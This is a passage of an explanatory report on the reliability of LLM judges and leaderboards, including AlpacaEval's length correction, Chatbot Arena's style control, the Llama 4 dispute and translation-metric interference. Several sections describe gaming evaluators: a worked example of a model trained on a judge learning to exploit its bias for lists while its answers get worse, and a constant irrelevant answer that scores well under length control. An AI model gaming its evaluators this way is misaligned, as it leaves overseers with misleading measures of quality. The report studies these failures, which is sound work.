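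Several experiments suggest that style explains part of judges' preference for their own answers. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias towards its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, although removing all stylistic cues by paraphrasing could reverse it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that judges tend to give higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, which is text that is easier for a language model to predict. A judge could therefore favour its own answers because their style is familiar, without recognising them as its own. Another model could gain the same advantage by writing in that style.

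Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models trained to have different characters scored the same stories differently. They only slightly favoured stories written by models with their own character or from their own model family.

Asking for a more detailed verdict can reduce LLM judges' self-preference. Yang and colleagues had four biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced it by 31.5% on average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased self-preference slightly.

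### Stories by reasoning models

The largest recent gap between a judge and readers involves fiction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with stories by models without that training. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of stories based on 20 premises and chose the story they preferred in each pair, without knowing which model wrote which.

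| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs where the judge favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic reasoning length, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The judge combined several versions of Llama and Qwen and scored each story on five qualities, including empathy and narrative complexity. Position bias can't explain the scores, because the judge rated each story separately. Literal self-preference, where a model favors its own writing, can't explain them either, because neither Llama nor Qwen wrote any of the stories.

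The columns overstate the gap somewhat because one counts individual votes and the other counts pairs. If each vote independently had a 55.2% chance of going to the reasoning model, a majority of the seven readers would choose it in about 61% of pairs, still far below 98.3%. For the DeepSeek models, the judge and the readers leaned in opposite directions.

Readers' overall preference is less clear, since none of the overall results in the readers' column differs significantly from an even split. Two readers agreed on which story was better only 51.9% of the time, and individual readers chose the reasoning model in 36.7% to 80% of pairs. Readers agreed unanimously on a few pairs, and the researchers found that different readers consistently valued different qualities. The judge's near-unanimous preference therefore did not reflect the division in readers' tastes. The same judge's scores had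 correlated with human ratings at 0.644 on an earlier set of stories that differed more in quality, so good agreement on those stories did not guarantee good agreement on closer pairs.

Sentence length may explain some of the judge's preference for the reasoning models' stories, but most of it remains unexplained. GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average than GPT-4o's, and the judge gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (correlation −0.70). Readers also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences, so this is not purely a judge's bias. The two DeepSeek models differed little in sentence length, yet the judge favoured R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain the preference either, because the reasoning models' stories were harder for Llama 3.1 to predict.

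### Stories by people and by machines

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared 100 stories that people had written for an online writing forum with 100 stories by five language models. Human readers and an LLM judge rated them out of 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without being told who had written them. These are some of the averages:

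| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The LLM judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, while readers did so on only two, elaboration and authenticity. For six qualities, including creativity and originality, the judge gave every machine story the maximum score, so those scores can't be used to rank the machine stories or to tell whether a new model writes better stories than an old one.

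Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but the stories came from five different models, so a general preference for machine-like style may be a better description.

The judge also appears to have assessed creativity differently from readers. Its creativity scores correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores and not at all with its surprise scores, while readers' creativity ratings correlated most strongly with qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. For the human-written stories, the judge's rankings agreed modestly with readers' ratings on elaboration (Kendall's tau of 0.31) but hardly at all on surprise (0.01). Detail is probably easier for a judge to assess than whether a plot will surprise someone, because detail is visible on the page.

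### Summaries, where judges and readers agreed

LLM judges don't always prefer machine writing. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of texts. Crowd workers ranked the summaries without knowing their source. The human summaries won 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

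The same five models then judged the summaries, excluding their own. They preferred the human summaries slightly more often than people did, choosing them in 70% to 95% of comparisons. Both the judges and people rated the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. But crowd workers rated GPT-5.4 and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points above the human writers for coherence on a 5-point scale, and the judges rated several models equal to or slightly above the human writers for coherence or conciseness.

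The task probably explains much of the contrast with fiction. Judges can check a summary against its source for missing or invented facts, which they were asked about separately from style, but a short story has no source to check. People also clearly favored the human summaries, while they saw little difference between the human and machine stories. Judges may be most influenced by superficial features when the texts differ little in content.

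### Does training give judges a taste for predictable writing?

Post-training, which turns a basic language model into an assistant, tends to make its writing more predictable. If it also made the model prefer predictable writing, an LLM judge would reward the same blandness that post-training produces. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this idea with two openly available 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the model from each training stage, starting with the basic version, write short stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family.

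As expected, training made the models' writing more predictable, but it hardly changed their judgments. As measured by an outside model, the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24–25% less surprising per token than the basic model's, and the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7–9% less surprising. When the models judged which of two stories was better, training did not raise any model's estimated preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point. The test used only ten story prompts, so it couldn't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

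This doesn't contradict the finding that judges tend to overrate predictable text. The base OLMo-2 model already leaned slightly towards predictable stories, so this preference may come from a model's initial training.

Post-training did affect the judges in other ways. When asked which story was "more creative", the trained models favoured longer stories more than the basic versions did, and the order of the stories affected the final versions' choices more. The researchers also checked whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. Asked which was better, every model chose the real story at least 88% of the time. Asked which was more creative, both basic models usually chose the real story, but all the trained ones failed. The trained OLMo-2 models mostly picked whichever text was labelled A, while one Zephyr model chose the scrambled words 87% of the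 time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that it treated "creative" as "unusual".

Larger models may not make this mistake, and the study didn't compare the verdicts on real stories with readers' preferences. Still, its results are evidence against the idea that when a model's writing changes, its judgments must change in the same way.

### How a bias becomes a target

A judge's bias can go years without affecting a ranking, then become a serious problem once a developer trains a system on the judge's scores. Suppose a judge's score is the quality of an answer plus a bonus of 0.8 if the answer is a list. Systems A, B and C differ in quality but use lists equally often, so they get the same average bonus and the judge ranks them correctly. A's developer then trains it on the judge's scores. A learns to write every answer as a list, even though this lowers quality by 0.1 for each answer that would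 have been better as prose.

| System | Average quality | Answers in list form | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before training | 7.00 | 30% | 7.24 |
| B | 7.20 | 30% | 7.44 |
| C | 7.40 | 30% | 7.64 |
| A after training | 6.93 | 100% | 7.73 |

Each time A turns an answer into a list, the answer loses 0.1 in quality but gains 0.7 in score. Training therefore reinforces lists until A uses them everywhere. A moves from last place to first under the same judge, while its answers get slightly worse.

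The original ranking was correct only because the untrained systems used lists equally often. If one of them had used many more lists, the ranking could have been wrong before any training. The comparison of reasoning models is probably a real example of this, since nobody had trained the story-writing models on that judge.

Some biases are easier for a system to exploit than others. A model can't control whether its answer appears first or second, so position bias mostly adds noise to training, and judging each pair in both orders removes much of that noise. Formatting, tone and jargon are features of the text, so training can increase them directly. The effect of self-preference depends on which model is being trained. If a judge overrates all of one model's drafts by the same amount, the bias doesn't affect which of those drafts it prefers. But if the judge overrates a style, any model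 can score higher by imitating it.

A ceiling effect causes a different problem. If a judge gives all of a model's stories 5 out of 5, the scores provide no reason to prefer one draft to another. A draft that reads more like a human-written story might even score lower, and training on those scores would then make that kind of writing rarer.

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that training on judges' verdicts can amplify their biases, and *Auditing the Judge* raises the same concern about long, formal or heavily structured answers. Neither warning is based on an experiment that trained a system on a biased judge. The research-plan study at Meta provides some direct evidence, since its later plans gained unnecessary detail that only the judge used in training rewarded.

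## How have win-rate benchmarks been corrected, and what do the corrections miss?

One way to correct for a judge's bias is to estimate its effect and remove it from the score. The best-documented example is a correction for answer length on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The corrected scores rank chatbots in nearly the same order as human voters on Chatbot Arena did. But a small model tuned with a reward model still did much better on AlpacaEval than in the arena. The arena's operators have also had to correct human votes for similar biases.

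### How AlpacaEval works

AlpacaEval has 805 fixed instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. The tested model and a baseline model both answer each instruction. In version 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The judge receives the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions, the win rate is 60%.

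AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing a single model and later became a public leaderboard. Its designers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because the people whose choices they had studied also favoured longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leaderboard then revealed that developers could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

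One extra sentence in the prompt was enough to exploit length. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to "Answer with as much detail as possible", its win rate against its own normal answers was 64.3%, compared with 22.9% when they told it to be concise but include all the necessary information.

### Removing the effect of length

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

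P(tested model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

where the logistic function turns a number into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the terms are

model term = θ_m − θ_b

length term = φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation)

instruction term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The model term is the general advantage of the tested model m over the baseline b. In the length term, φ measures how strongly the judge's preference depends on length. The tanh function limits the effect of very long answers. A length difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96, and the value never exceeds 1. In the instruction term, γ_x describes how hard instruction x is for the baseline, and the ψ values describe how much that matters for each model.

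The researchers estimate γ_x once, using all models on the leaderboard, then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model leaves the old scores unchanged. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length difference to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

Suppose the model term is −0.4 and φ is 0.8. On each of two instructions, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61.

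| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.40 | −0.40 | |
| Instruction term | +0.50 | −0.50 | |
| Length term | +0.61 | +0.61 | |
| Win probability with the length term | 67% | 43% | 55% |
| Win probability without it | 52% | 29% | 41% |

The model seems to beat the baseline, but according to the regression, its lead is due to answer length. The regression predicts that the model would lose most comparisons if both systems' answers were equally long.

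Dubois and colleagues repeated the test with the two prompts to see how far the correction helped. These are the win rates for three of their six models:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Normal: raw | Normal: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
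| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

The correction made the scores much less sensitive to the prompt, but Claude 2.1 still gained five points when asked for detail, enough to match the score of GPT-4's normal answers. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a detailed answer can contain more useful information.

The correction also created a new way to cheat. The researchers cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters, and its raw win rate was 3.7%. An early version of the regression attributed the losses to short answers and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Adding a penalty for large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

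### What a correlation of 0.98 can hide

Across 38 models, length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement was not quite significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). Of two simpler corrections, averaging separately over longer and shorter answers reached 0.95, and rescaling the win rate by length reached 0.96.

Proprietary models generally moved up the AlpacaEval ranking after the correction. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, gained 20 places. The biggest losses were among open models trained on preferences. One of them, a version of Mistral from the company Snorkel that picked the best of 16 answers, wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's and dropped eight places.

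Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's preference for length. It does, but the developers may not have intended to exploit that preference. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) note in *RainbowPO* that direct preference optimization (DPO) can make a model's answers much longer than even the preferred answers in its training data. But the open model Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, which wrote fairly short answers, gained five places.

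A high correlation across many models says little about any single one. The usual formula for rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a benchmark ranks 38 models exactly as voters do, except that it puts the voters' 14th-best model first. That model is 13 places too high, and the 13 models it overtook are each one place too low. The sum of d² is 169 + 13 = 182, and ρ is 0.98. The correlation is as high as the one Dubois and colleagues found, yet the benchmark is wrong about which model is best.

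The 38 models also ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes it easier to rank most of them correctly. They were already on the leaderboard when the corrected score was introduced, so their developers couldn't have optimised for it. A model later tuned for the score might benefit from errors in it that had little effect on the original 38, just as tuning translation systems on learned metrics probably lowered those metrics' agreement with people.

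Length control also can't correct for habits that appear in every answer. The regression estimates a model's φ from whether the judge favours the model more on instructions where its answers are relatively long. If a model wrote every answer as a list or in a confident tone, that habit wouldn't vary between instructions, so any advantage it gave would be counted in the model term, which the correction treats as quality. Dubois and colleagues point out that other features can be added to the regression in the same way as length, but evaluators have to know which ones to add.

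A benchmark that corrects for length can still reward irrelevant answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% for a model that gave the same irrelevant answer to every instruction.

### A small model that beat GPT-4 Turbo

Real models can also do far better on AlpacaEval than with human voters. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, describe a variant of DPO that treats

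r(x, y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y | x)

as the reward for answer y, where |y| is its length in tokens and π is the model being trained. Dividing by the length gives the average log-probability per token, so an answer's reward doesn't fall simply because it has more tokens. Training raises the reward of the preferred answer until it exceeds that of the rejected one by a set margin.

The team applied this to a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. For each training prompt, the model generated several answers, and a separate reward model picked the best and worst as a preference pair. The table compares the resulting model with three others. The arena ranks for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude come from August 2024 and the Gemma ranks from a September report, so small differences in rank don't mean much.

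| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B with SimPO | 65.9% | 72.4% | 1,833 | 25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 46.1% | 55.0% | 1,802 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 9B before SimPO | 38.1% | 51.1% | 1,571 | 36 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.1% | 40.5% | 1,388 | 16 |

On AlpacaEval, the SimPO model beat GPT-4 Turbo by 17 points, but GPT-4 Turbo ranked well above it in the arena. Length doesn't explain the discrepancy, since the two models' answers were almost equally long.

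SimPO raised the model 11 places in the voters' rankings and made it the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The benchmark correctly showed that the model had improved but gave an inaccurate comparison with much larger models.

SimPO training can't be the whole explanation either. Before that training, Gemma already beat Claude 3 Opus by almost 11 points on AlpacaEval while ranking 20 places below it in the arena. AlpacaEval's instructions are fairly simple and all in English, so a small model may do well on them but worse on the harder or non-English questions that arena visitors ask. The judge model's preferences could also have contributed, but separating the two causes would require human votes on AlpacaEval's instructions.

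Meng and colleagues also report a 59.1% win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions that Chatbot Arena users submitted. GPT-4 Turbo is again the judge, but the opponent is the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The win rate is therefore not comparable with the one on AlpacaEval, and beating that opponent was much less impressive by the autumn of 2024.

Developers can also tune a training method to a benchmark without using its judge as a reward. To build RainbowPO, Zhao and colleagues compared components from more than ten variants of DPO, largely by their AlpacaEval scores, and combined the ones that helped. RainbowPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 51.7%. Choosing methods by their scores is a form of best-of-n selection, so part of the gain may come from methods that happen to suit the judge.

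### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues treated the arena as a "silver standard" because surface features may also sway its voters. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group that ran the site, tried to measure this effect. People had been asking why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

LMSYS extended the Bradley–Terry model with four style features: answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The log-odds that model A beats model B become

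s_A − s_B + Σ γ_k z_k

where s is a model's strength with style controlled for, z_k is the difference between the two answers on feature k, and γ_k is the effect of that feature on votes. Each difference is relative to the total:

(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

before a final rescaling. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

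All models share the same γ, unlike in AlpacaEval's correction, where each model has its own φ. If one model always writes at length, the regression can still use votes on other models to estimate how much it benefits. These are some of the changes in rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
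| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Even so, controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up more than controlling for length alone did.

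Arena voters also favoured longer answers, yet removing the effect of length from the AlpacaEval judge's scores brought those scores closer to the voters' uncorrected ranking. The judge therefore probably favoured length more than the voters did. Removing the effect completely may go too far, since people share some of that preference.

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational. A model that explains its reasoning may give answers that are both longer and more often correct, and the regression could attribute to length some of the votes those answers won by being correct. Researchers could separate these effects by randomly varying the length or formatting of answers while keeping the content the same, and LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added the number of emoji and the emotional tone of the answers to the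 regression, but its analysis is also observational.

### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a downloadable model. Its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *llama 4*, gave an arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second in the arena and fifth with style control. When the operators, by then called LMArena, tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

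LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. That version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this model to appeal to human voters. Meta had labelled the version experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But Meta had not pointed out that the result didn't apply to the version people could download.

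This case differs from the mismatches between judges and readers because people did vote for the experimental version. Its high rank accurately reflected their votes but was misleading about the model developers would be using.

Style control accounted for little of the difference, since it lowered the experimental version by only three places. The original style features didn't include emoji or tone, which may explain some of the rest, and the two versions may also have differed in substance. The Decoder cautions that the gaps between models' scores were often small, so a drop of 30 places can overstate the difference in quality.

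### The Leaderboard Illusion

The Llama 4 dispute was part of a wider argument about how companies tested models in the arena. Companies could test several variants and publish only the best one's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the arena. The study found that Meta had tested 27 anonymous variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025.

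Testing several variants of a model and keeping the highest scorer is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, with human votes as the metric. Singh and colleagues estimated its effect by simulation. One passage of their paper gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, and another gives about 100 points from testing ten. On the arena's scale, a 50-point lead means winning 57% of comparisons, and a 100-point lead means 64%.

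LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the simulated gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

LMArena's figure is reasonable if the variants are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. With 3,000 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 6 points on the arena's scale. The highest of 50 scores with that much noise would be about 14 points too high on average. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants.

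Singh and colleagues also ran two tests in the real arena. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, and the other pair's did too, though only slightly. The tests show that luck can change a model's rank, but they are too small to measure the usual benefit of private testing.

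New votes played no part in choosing the variant, so they remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. But if a company picks the variant with the most appealing style, new voters will probably like that style too. LMArena sees this as a benefit of testing because it helps companies find their best models. That argument is fair if votes measure what users need, but weaker if the chosen variant differs from the others mainly in formatting and tone.

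The two sides also disagreed about data. Companies can collect users' questions when their models appear in the arena, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with only their weights published (29.7%). Together, the two groups make up 38.6%.

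Past questions are useful for training partly because many recur. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data but with different shares of arena conversations. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

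| Share of arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena-Hard win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the arena. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have gained as much in the arena. The objection is sound, and it also applies to developers who present Arena-Hard scores as evidence of human preference. The small fall on MMLU isn't strong evidence of overfitting either, because a model can get better at answering people's questions without getting better at multiple-choice ones.

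Singh and colleagues recommended that the arena publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. LMArena kept its policy of publishing scores only for publicly available models and said that any company could test multiple variants. It did agree to label some scores as provisional, and since September 2025 a model tested anonymously before its release has carried a "preliminary" tag until it collects enough new votes.

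### Which benchmarks are still in use

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is still a major ranking, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new models up to late October 2026. Style control appears to have become the default for ordinary chat by August 2025, when the operators made an exception for search because style affected votes differently there.

Arena's operators have continued to find biases in the votes. In May 2026 they began counting votes from comparisons inserted into conversations with a single model. In these comparisons, voters tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. The operators added a term for each bias to their regression, much as they had done for length.

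Arena has also started to use evidence other than votes. Its ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, includes signs of success or failure during real use, such as whether users download the files an agent produces or have to retry a request. One of these measures tracks how reliably agents run commands. Simple rules had misclassified some failures, so Arena now uses an LLM judge to help calculate it.

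Like Arena, Scale AI corrects human votes. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for each answer's length, formatting and loading time.

AlpacaEval 2 and the original Arena-Hard were still standard research benchmarks in early 2025, when *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) used both to compare training methods. It is less clear how widely researchers use them in 2026. Both compare each model's answers with those of a model from 2023, and a 9-billion-parameter model was already winning 72% of AlpacaEval comparisons in 2024, so they probably can't separate the strongest current models.

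## Does a different metric, a panel or a stronger judge solve the problem?

A developer who distrusts a score can evaluate the system with a metric that wasn't used to build it, combine several metrics or judges, or switch to a stronger judge. Each remedy has worked in some experiments and failed in others. The results depend largely on whether the new evaluator makes the same mistakes as the old one, because if it does, it will overrate the same texts.

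### A different metric

Pombal and colleagues found that filtering a model's training data distorted the scores less than MBR did. Here are some of their English→Chinese results for models trained on different selections of data. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Data selected by | chrF | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 24.36 | 59.71 | 67.79 | 70.19 | 3.78 |
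| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 62.73 | 72.99 | 74.35 | 2.86 |
| xCOMET without references | 26.13 | 59.05 | 68.54 | 75.27 | 2.97 |
| MetricX without references | 24.04 | 61.87 | 72.08 | 74.85 | 2.66 |

The xCOMET and MetricX scores in the table come from the versions that use a reference, while the filters used the versions that don't. On each metric, the model whose data the other version had selected still scored best, so switching to another version of the same metric doesn't remove the interference. The CometKiwi selection has the best evidence of a real gain, because it beat random sampling on all nine metrics in the study, including chrF and BLEU.

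MBR produced more disagreement. The baseline in the next table is greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next word.

| Translations chosen by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 |
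| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 1.42 |

A developer who used COMET for MBR might follow the usual advice and report only xCOMET and MetricX. Both improved, although chrF fell. Learned translation metrics have similar designs and are trained on similar ratings, so they can share errors. COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations correlate at 0.75. Some of that correlation comes from both metrics responding to quality, but some may come from shared errors.

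Pombal and colleagues compared scores translation by translation to see where the disagreement came from. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, chrF and COMET moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. When they kept the small model and added MBR with COMET, the two metrics moved together for about 63%, and for roughly a third of translations COMET rose while chrF fell. MBR with BLEURT distorted the COMET scores in a similar way, though less. They found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings from the 2024 competition.

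LLM judges behaved like the learned metrics. For Chinese→English, MBR with the judge Prometheus 2 raised that judge's own score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. MBR with another judge, InstructScore, also lowered COMET and chrF. Using either judge slightly raised the other's score, so evaluating with both judges would have shown a gain even though both translation metrics fell.

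When learned metrics rise and chrF falls, it is tempting to believe chrF, but chrF also penalises good paraphrases. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, found cases that point in opposite directions. They generated up to 1,024 translations of each passage, kept the one CometKiwi scored highest, and evaluated it with other metrics. For English→Japanese, four bilingual annotators also rated 50 passages per model on the 100-point ESA scale:

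| Model size | One random translation | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The learned metrics correctly showed that selection helped. BLEU and chrF++ never scored a small model with selection above a larger model without it, but the annotators did. For English→Icelandic, the learned metrics' scores also rose steadily, while BLEU and chrF++ scores fell for every model except the largest. Many of the selected translations contained passages in unrelated languages, such as Chinese, so the lower BLEU and chrF++ scores were probably justified. Nobody rated the Icelandic output, but a reader of Icelandic would almost certainly have noticed these passages.

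The Japanese gains look larger than they would in ordinary use, because the baseline was a random sample from the model rather than its greedy translation. But they still show that a learned metric can choose good translations in a language it handles well, and that other learned metrics can correctly confirm the gain. A different metric is most useful when it detects errors the first one misses. Even a simple word count could do that for Icelandic, but it mostly added confusion for Japanese.

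### Correcting the score instead

Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated score with MintAdjust, a method that needs no human ratings. It takes translations from a system that didn't use the suspect metric, here COMET, and scores them with COMET and several other metrics. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, learns to predict each translation's COMET score from the other scores. For the system tuned on COMET, MintAdjust uses the predicted score instead of the actual one. If a translation has a COMET score of 90 but its other scores usually go with a COMET score of 86, it gets 86.

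They tested it on Unbabel's 2024 entry, which had used MBR with COMET, by comparing it with every other rated system in 11 language pairs. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, considers confidence as well as order. For each pair of systems, it is

1 − |p_human − p_metric|

where the p-values express how strongly the human ratings and the metric's scores support one system over the other. If the p-values are 0.02 and 0.30, the pair scores 0.72. The last column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

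| Metric | All opponents | Strong opponents |
|---|---|---|
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

Overall, MintAdjust was no better than the score it was meant to correct. Its lead against strong opponents is small and rests on about 30 comparisons. Although COMET had been used to choose the translations, it agreed with people at least as well as MetricX and xCOMET, which had not, so replacing it with either one alone would have gained nothing.

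Using only reference-based metrics as inputs raised MintAdjust's accuracy across all opponents to 0.8512. But a simple average of those metrics for each translation reached 0.8457, so most of the improvement came from the choice of metrics and little from the correction. Pombal and colleagues compared these variants on the same test data, so the best results may be partly due to luck. MintAdjust also can't remove an error that all its input metrics share with COMET, because that error inflates the inputs too.

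### Several metrics at once

Developers can improve the translations themselves by combining metrics when choosing among candidates. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each passage, then selected one by MBR with a single metric, by a quality estimation metric, or by an ensemble. The simplest ensemble ranks the candidates by each metric and selects the one with the best average rank.

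Raters marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese into English. The same person rated every version of a passage, so differences in strictness between raters did not affect the comparison. The MQM scores run from 0 to 25, and lower is better.

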